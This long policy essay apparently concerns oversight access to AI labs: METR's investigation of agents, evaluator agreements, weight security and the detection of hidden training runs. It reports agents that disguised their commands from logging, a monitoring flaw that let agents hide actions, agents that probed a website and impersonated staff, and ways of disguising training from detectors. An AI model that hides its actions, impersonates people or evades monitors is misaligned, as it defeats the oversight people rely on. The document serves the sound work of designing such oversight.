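METR worked from two main sets of records that OpenAI supplied: a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. In its first report, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to answer them. METR noted in its second report that the records were incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back on 15 and 16 August and provided a more comprehensive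 set of transcripts.

The extra time corrected at least one misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" appeared repeatedly in the agents' messages, and METR took it for a phase of one of their projects. The team did not learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. METR says that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that the broader data greatly strengthened the report. But OpenAI could have declined to extend the visit, and an authority with only the first two days of evidence might have misread who was organizing the agents.

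METR also depended on OpenAI for the computing resources to analyze the records. The transcripts were so long that the team had AI agents do much of the reading, though it describes these agents as "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for querying models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also let the team send queries faster than its usual limits allow. A safety authority without its own computing budget would have to ask the lab for this much help each time something went wrong.

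The records had faults that better analysis could not fully fix. They left out a small fraction of the attack-related activity. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands, though only on a small scale. METR has since argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure. At a joint lab, the safety authority could receive its own copy of the logs as the system writes them, in storage that neither staff nor agents can alter.

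OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions, and it wrote that OpenAI had not, apart from what the text points out.

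### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its assignment.

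Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment and controls, or those of their successors. They will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

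UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, as well as results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. This is much of what Apollo had asked for in its proposal for assessing training runs. The access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavorable.

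METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) that quotes OpenAI's description of the terms, reports that METR will set its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring itself.

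Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its own platform to analyze what happens inside models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but the work is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The nonprofit research lab Transluce has published the most detailed terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the lab will judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce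 sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Training records, code and checkpoints for agreed claims and models | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
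| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI selects | The published terms list no interviews |
| Redactions | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | What kind of material is missing and whether the removal was justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

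Anthropic's approach is better suited to finding problems that nobody thought to put in the contract. Disputes are easier to settle under OpenAI's approach because they concern named records rather than the meaning of "employee-like". Anthropic ties METR's access to that of its risk assessment teams, so if the company told those teams less, METR might learn less too. The safest arrangement for a joint lab would combine the two approaches, with a general right to see whatever any employee can see and a list of records that the authority receives in any case.

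### How a lab can narrow the access it grants

The most obvious way for a company to narrow evaluators' access is to choose whom they can talk to. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning is unlikely to want the company told before she has explained her concern.

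Apollo can't publish information from discussions with approved OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm her statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not report the statement itself.

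There is a fair reason for the attestation rule, since employees can be wrong and a casual remark may not reflect what the company knows. The rule would do more harm in a joint lab if it limited what the authority could use as well as what it could publish. Some evidence for a halt may exist only in people's memories, and management would then decide whether to certify evidence against its own project. The authority could instead show management the employee's statement and set a short deadline for a reply.

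Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI also decides whether to grant those requests. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI has some reason to agree, because its refusals would be published. But the report will come after the assessment, and a public complaint some weeks later would be of little help in a contested halt.

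If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This is more than many evaluators have had, and a joint lab could copy this arrangement by letting the authority appeal to the governing council. The council would need to answer quickly, because a dispute that moved up through two levels of management could take up much of a six-week assessment.

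The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The public version cannot include results about internal-only models, even though Transluce will be able to study at least one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Any model still in training is unreleased, so a similar rule in a joint lab would bar the authority from publishing results about any model it might want to halt. The authority could still act if it was free to give its full findings to the member governments, but those governments would have trouble explaining the halt to anyone else.

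Delay can limit access even when no one refuses a request. Transluce's work was due to begin about twelve weeks after Altman's pledge. In the Hugging Face case, METR received the fuller set of transcripts about a month after the period it was investigating. Such delays are tolerable when evaluators are reporting on past events, but an authority that waits a month for data during a training run may assess a checkpoint that the lab has already moved beyond.

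The evaluators also depend on the lab's equipment, which is less obvious. OpenAI provides Transluce's on-site devices and infrastructure, though Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the models. Apollo will receive behaviors that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. This saves a lot of searching, but an evaluator who looked only at flagged behaviors would repeat the monitors' mistakes. Apollo and METR will also be able to examine training records, and METR has been asked specifically to look for failures that the monitors missed. A safety authority would also need the raw records and the right to run its own search software on them, since its inspectors could otherwise find only what the lab's search tools were built to find.

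### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

At the start of October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. Tomek Korbak had worked on its safety team, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had worked on alignment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organization. The first reports did not identify the organization or the material. Korbak later said his dismissal concerned METR, for which he had been OpenAI's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

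OpenAI first said that an investigation had confirmed that the three staffers it fired mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A few days later, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company added that they had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, but did not publish the details.

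The researchers give a different account. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In their joint letter, the researchers say Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

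The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Mowshowitz notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but also that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal. If OpenAI is right, staff whose work involved outside safety groups broke its rules on handling information. If the researchers are right, the company punished them for cooperating or for raising concerns. The effect on evaluators may be similar either way, because the researchers' former colleagues have reason to say less to the next evaluator.

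In the letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to a staff memo it shared with the Wall Street Journal. A joint lab could have a simpler rule, because its safety authority would be part of the same organization. Employees could show the authority anything they worked on without asking permission, with legal protection if management retaliated. The main exception would be secrets that a member state had supplied under its own conditions.

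### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Critics say the November agreements fall short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment.

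OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that the company has a process for giving them statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pledge that six tech companies signed in September.

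The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo had written in September that meaningful external testing requires employee-equivalent access, and it describes its own pilot as a first step toward broader rights. The lack of standards reasonably explains caution about the details, but it is a weak explanation for so large a gap, because Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier. OpenAI may still meet the pledge later. OpenAI and Transluce both intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

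The lack of Slack access would matter to a safety authority. Von Arx argues that evaluators need to see what employees tell one another. In a dispute over whether to stop a training run, the best evidence might be a conversation in which engineers discussed a worrying result or planned the next stage. An authority that received only finished documents would probably learn of that conversation late, if at all.

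### How far METR can press the companies

METR depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses and is open about the limits this creates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

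METR says that, partly because it needs good working relationships, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. During the Hugging Face investigation, it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and it says this influenced some drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by the conclusions of both reports.

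METR published two reviews of Anthropic in the autumn, each limited to one section of the company's August risk report. The first, published on 20 October, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, published on 5 November, covers the risks of automating AI research. A reviewer who starts from such a report is mostly checking an argument the company has already made. The October review appeared five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, so it probably drew little on that access. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR as questioning the risk report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

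The evidence behind such a verdict is clearer in METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from the spring, in which METR tried to mark where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. That evidence included material from a previous review: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had written much of this material itself. With employee-like access, METR should be able to compare such answers with the underlying records.

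METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. It can't compel a company to accept these terms. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* would consider legally requiring investigations of incidents above a preset severity, and wants investigators to have the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The founders of a joint lab could write such a threshold into its treaty. If an agent escaped from a test environment, for example, the authority's investigators could enter without an invitation and stay until they had traced the cause.

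## What it costs in security to let overseers near model weights

Investigators who can enter a lab uninvited can also remove material from it. Labs often give this as their reason for limiting access. A safety authority with broad rights could become a serious security risk if nobody planned for it, and the severity depends on what might leak and where the overseers work.

### What a lab can lose

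The worst loss would be the weights, because a thief who copies them has the whole model, can run it without the lab's monitoring and can train away its refusals. The lab can't recall the copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A rival can also make an approximate copy without the weights through distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

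A lab's methods can also leak, including its training code, choice of data and cluster design. Auditors who examine a training run have to read a lot of this material. A competitor with the methods and enough chips could build a similar model without stealing any weights. A 2025 US indictment accused a former Google employee of taking information about the hardware and software behind the company's AI supercomputers.

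Finally, an evaluator can carry information to a rival without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies may transfer tacit knowledge, or know-how that nobody writes down. For example, an evaluator who has seen a training method fail at one company might stop asking about it at the next, and an attentive engineer there could guess why. METR ran this risk in the pilot for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four rival companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A joint lab's safety authority would oversee only one lab, so this problem would mostly disappear, although its inspectors could still carry knowledge to their home governments or future employers.

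### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including engineers from frontier labs, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and asked for comments on drafts between sessions. Participants and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026. Google supported the project.

The resulting table has a row for each kind of access and a column for each way things can go wrong. The text lists seven kinds of access, but the table has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results. The columns are model theft, capability reconstruction (learning enough about the methods to build a similar model), manipulation of the model, bypassing its safety controls, weaponization, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. A "high" rating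 means the attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access.

| Kind of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Changing the model (fine-tuning, editing activations or weights) | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponization, persistence |
| Reading the model's internals (activations, weights, architecture) | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
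| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, persistence |
| Queries and outputs | Safety bypass |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and outside connections | Persistence |
| Configuration, such as the standing instructions a model receives | None |

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access. They base their ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples, including the Google case, don't involve evaluators. Their matrix is therefore a good checklist, but a lab can't use it to estimate how likely any of these losses is.

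The rows are also too broad for someone drafting an access right. One row covers reading both activations and weights, but an auditor who receives only activations from a server doesn't have a file she could run elsewhere. Fine-tuning, the most effective method in the UK sandbagging game, shares a row with altering the safety controls. Manipulation is mainly dangerous if the auditor changes the model other people will use. If she fine-tunes a disposable copy in an isolated environment, the main remaining risk is that someone misuses or steals that copy before the lab deletes it.

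Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual safeguards by risk. They suggest protecting against theft with environments that block exports, personnel screening, and clauses requiring evaluators to destroy data. They suggest protecting against capability reconstruction with interfaces limited to the agreed task, need-to-know approval, and reviews of evaluators' query patterns. Credentials should expire automatically. They list no safeguards for manipulation, though "sandboxed fine-tuning", which they list under safety bypass, would help.

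The developer is responsible for every technical safeguard on the list. That is reasonable for a company with a contractor on its premises, and the study deliberately excludes government regulators. A safety authority couldn't accept some of these safeguards, such as need-to-know approval of each request, because the lab would then decide what information its overseer needs.

### Why each person, device and copy adds risk

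If $n$ people can each leak the weights, with an independent chance $p$ per year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a lab has 500 employees with access, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking the weights through malice, carelessness or a stolen password. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 39%. Adding 20 inspectors who are as careful as the staff raises it to 41%. If each inspector is ten times as likely to leak as an employee, it rises to 50%. These figures are invented, but they show that a few more people make little difference at a large lab unless they are much more likely to leak than the staff.

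Each additional device or copy adds risk. An attacker can infect any laptop that connects to the weights, and every stored copy needs its own guards, administrators and backups. A copy at another site also exposes the weights to people who have no role in the audit, such as that site's technicians.

Letting overseers work on the lab's premises is less risky than giving them a copy of the weights to hold elsewhere. An inspector on the premises works behind the lab's existing defenses, and the lab can shut off her account if someone steals her password. Once a copy has left, the lab has to trust its holder to guard it and later delete it. A safety authority that runs its own copy of each checkpoint could keep it on its own machines inside the lab's building, which would add administrators but not a second site to defend.

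### How the safeguards work and what they prevent

In a supervised room, an inspector leaves her phone outside and reads documents on a terminal with no printer or internet connection, often with an escort present. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document rooms and escorts. This works for a 100-page safety plan but not for a million transcripts, which nobody can read without software. Interviews can't be confidential if an escort is listening, and the lab has to spare staff to do the escorting.

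A lab-issued laptop lets the lab block outside networks and storage drives, and wipe the machine when the work is over. OpenAI used such devices in its summer exercise with METR and Redwood. But the inspector can't install her own analysis tools without permission, and whoever administers the laptop can probably read her notes. The authority could avoid both problems by owning its laptops and leaving them in the building overnight.

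The lab can also run queries on the auditor's behalf. She might ask for the activations at one layer while the model answers 3,000 questions. A server next to the weights computes them and returns only the results. Charnock and colleagues expect such interfaces to support some white-box methods without releasing the weights. But the auditor can use only the operations the interface offers, so she can't easily try a method its builders didn't think of. The results can also reveal some of the lab's methods, because output probabilities can be enough to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

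A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The lab supplies encrypted weights, and the auditor supplies encrypted tests. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the program inside, which lets both sides check that the program is the one they agreed on before they release their decryption keys. Only the agreed results leave the enclave. This also protects the auditor, since the lab never sees the test questions and can't train the model to pass them.

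Enclaves are poorly suited to exploratory work because both sides have to approve each new program, and in such work one strange answer suggests the next experiment. According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time, and privacy-preserving tools in general probably need to become more efficient before labs can rely on them for large computations.

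Split keys protect weights in storage. The lab encrypts the file and divides the key so that, for example, any two of three holders can open it. To make the shares, a computer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point reveals nothing, because a line can run from it to any possible key. To require $k$ holders, the computer uses a random curve with $k$ coefficients instead:

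$$f(x)=s+a_1x+\dots+a_{k-1}x^{k-1}$$

Here $s$ is the key, and any $k$ points determine the curve.

Split keys prevent an inspector from opening a stored checkpoint alone, which rules out most surprise tests. They don't protect a running model, because the chips normally need the decrypted weights. A joint lab could give one share each to its management, its safety authority and its governing council. Management and the authority would usually open checkpoints together, and the council could use its share if management refused.

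A log of every file the overseers open and every query they run would let someone spot an inspector copying far more than her work requires. But if managers can read the log, they can see which incident the authority is investigating and perhaps guess which employee reported it. The log could instead go to a security office that answers to the council and reports only suspected theft to managers.

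Charnock and colleagues also recommend temporary accounts and "least privilege", which means limiting evaluators to the information their role requires. Least privilege suits an audit with a narrow question better than it suits a safety authority, because an inspector looking for an unreported problem can't say in advance which files she will need.

### METR's precautions and the attacks on it

An evaluator also has to protect what it learns. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organization. When a lab gives it access to an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. Staff rehearse how to answer awkward questions. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal information. Staff also learn to watch for less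 obvious leaks, such as a meeting title on a room-booking screen or a bet on a prediction market.

METR also restricts most logins to approved devices and limits which programs its computers can run. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), a standard security audit, assesses whether its controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, but not whether they work in practice over a period of months.

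In March 2026, a METR researcher who had no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. According to METR (2026), the AI-written app on the server had a flaw that silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key (a password for sending queries to a model), and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of free credits on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use a lot of computing and often produce strange errors, and because nobody was paying for the credits.

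The second incident came closer to exposing the labs' secrets. In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database of unpublished results accessible through its public website. It had also included some sensitive model data in the database by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

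Neither incident exposed model weights, and METR could revoke the stolen key, whereas no lab can revoke stolen weights. This account comes from METR itself, although an outside security firm validated its findings on the March theft. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public website from its internal systems.

While METR assessed the May attack, it shut off its own staff's access to sensitive data, which also hindered its work. An authority that had to do this during a dispute over a halt would lose access to its evidence when it needed it most, so it should keep a backup inside the lab that doesn't depend on its office network.

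Evaluations can also create risks for third parties. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff. The events took place during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, and the agents accessed no private data. A safety authority that tests agents would need to isolate its experiments as strictly as the lab isolates the training run.

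### RAND's security levels and what followed

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a lab could probably stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 those agencies' highest-priority operations. The report advised labs to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and have outsiders test the defenses.

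Progress since then seems to have been limited. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, though this is one commentator's estimate. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorized users reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release through access Anthropic had given a contractor. According to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*, a July memo by the think tank IAPS recommended that the US government act to secure frontier models against theft. The memo also called for investment in outside evaluation, so IAPS evidently considered the two aims compatible.

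A joint lab would probably need to aim for level 5, because it would be an obvious target for any powerful state outside the project. At that level, the lab could reasonably set strict limits on where inspectors work and what they carry, and it would have to impose the same limits on its own engineers.

### Whether security is a pretext

Critics have reason to be suspicious when a lab cites security. In October 2026, CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings said that the information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A lab could therefore withhold evidence of danger and give an honest security reason for doing so. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also describes a "securitisation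 narrative" in which people increasingly treat access for governments, evaluators and cybersecurity researchers as a security matter.

The opposing claim is that overseers are the weakest point in security. METR's incidents give it some support, since hackers targeted a small nonprofit that may have looked like an easier route to frontier models than the labs. But the known leaks don't show that overseers are especially risky. The Google case concerned an employee, and the Mythos breach reportedly involved a contractor. LLaMA is the closest precedent, and Meta had given approved researchers the model itself. This record is only weak evidence that evaluators are safe, because so few of them have ever had deep access.

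Overseers also find security holes the lab has missed. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could access during a session. The attack worked about half the time. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

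The weakest-link argument is a strong reason not to let overseers hold copies elsewhere or use their own poorly protected devices. It is a much weaker reason to stop them from seeing the same material inside the lab, where hundreds of employees already have access and overseers would add little risk. If a lab won't show inspectors something its own contractors can see, and offers no safer way to examine it, the lab is probably using security as a pretext.

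Vetting is hard to judge from outside, because a lab can reject an inspector on security grounds without revealing the evidence. In a joint lab, the council's security office could vet candidates by a fixed deadline, applying the same standard to inspectors and engineers. Management could submit evidence against a candidate but could not veto the appointment.

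## Finding a training run that the lab has not declared

An inspector who has been vetted and admitted to the lab still needs a way to find out which training runs exist. If she may examine only the runs on the lab's list, a manager can avoid an inspection by leaving a run off it. Clean results from the declared runs would then be weak evidence about the lab as a whole. Engineers could also continue a halted run from a copied checkpoint without telling anyone.

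Most research on undeclared runs assumes a foreign verifier, such as an inspectorate checking whether a rival country is keeping a treaty. That verifier has to expect the operator to falsify any record it controls, so researchers have concentrated on sensors the operator can't reach. An internal safety authority could start with much more access. The lab's treaty can give it a permanent login to the job scheduler, power meters, network records and storage system, so it doesn't have to ask for the data. Its inspectors can also go to a rack of chips and find out what it is doing. But the people who run these systems work for the management under inspection, so the authority also needs a few instruments of its own.

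### Where a run leaves traces

The main difficulty is telling training from inference, which means running a model to get answers without changing it. Both use the same chips.

| Signal | What it shows | Who could alter it | Does it separate training from inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Who started which job, on which chips, for how long | System administrators | Only if the job's label is honest |
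| Chip counters | Each chip's activity, memory use, temperature and power | Whoever controls the software that reads them | Usually, but less well if someone disguises the work |
| Power draw | Electricity used by a chip, a rack or a building | Few people, if the authority owns the meter | Often for one chip, but only large runs for a building |
| Network traffic | Which chips exchange data, how much and how regularly | Network administrators, unless the authority has its own taps | Probably, for large runs |
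| Checkpoint storage | New sets of weights, and who opened the old ones | Storage administrators | In principle, because inference produces no new weights |
| Budgets | Spending on chips, electricity, data and rented computers | Finance staff and suppliers | No |
| Staff reports | What the work is for | Staff, or managers who put pressure on them | Yes, if someone knows and is willing to talk |

The natural place to start is the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. The authority can check this log against a record that somebody else keeps, such as power readings. If the log lists a rack as idle while the rack draws full power, the log is wrong. This check works less well if one administrator runs both systems and can make the records agree.

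Network records are useful because the chips in a large training run have to combine their results repeatedly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that frontier training might be recognizable from the number of chips involved, their steady use near full capacity and the pattern of communication between them. A service that answers users' questions also sends data between chips, but usually within smaller groups and with a load that follows demand. The experiments described below don't test network taps on their own, so the accuracy of taps alone is hard to judge.

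The authority could require the lab to trace every stored set of weights back to a declared run. Labs save checkpoints during long runs so that a crash does not erase all progress. These files are large, about two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each. The authority would learn of an undeclared run only after the first save, but that may be early enough to stop it.

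Invoices can arrive weeks after the work, but budgets can reveal computers that the authority does not meter, such as rented ones. Staff can also point to work outside the main cluster, and they may be the only people who can explain why someone did not declare a job.

### How well measurements separate training from inference

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether counters already built into chips can reveal training. They read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, then used the readings to train a classifier to recognize training. It was right 98.2% of the time. The readings show nothing about the data or the weights, so the lab could share them without exposing many secrets.

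The two then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The hardest disguises were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier caught between 43% and 87% of these cases when it had not seen that type of disguise before. It did worst on a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. This is encouraging for frontier runs, but the largest test used eight chips and a frontier run uses many thousands.

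The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of work other than training. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips that were all answering users' questions would produce about 3,000 false alarms at any moment. The authority would therefore have to look for groups of chips that the classifier flagged together for hours.

The counter readings also have to be genuine. The operator controls the software that reads the counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) that this software could report invented values or replay old ones. They instead clamped a current probe, of a kind an inspector could own, around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of current measurements, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. The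 clearest sign of training was the lower power draw while the chip updated the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. Their improved classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even though its training data did not include the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth, again the fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a lab that used them would need more chips or more time, and either would give the authority more chances to notice the run.

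A power meter on the whole building is much simpler than a probe on every chip, which would be expensive. In a large run, the chips alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective disguise they tried still hid 13% of runs after a full day, but with it the operator needed about 93% more computation to train the model equally well.

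All of this evidence comes from simulated power data. In every test, the hidden run made up at least a fifth of the AI load, and smaller training jobs counted as background. A building meter is therefore unlikely to reveal a run that uses 5% of a cluster.

A more basic problem is that these classifiers suit an agreement that forbids training, where any training is suspicious. A joint lab exists to train models, so most of its chips should be training. If engineers ran an unreported job on chips listed for a declared run, even a perfect classifier would only label the job "training", and nobody would look further.

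*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that comes closer to what a joint lab needs. An inspector first records the current a chip draws during its declared work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for more than eight of them. The test used one chip and a very small model.

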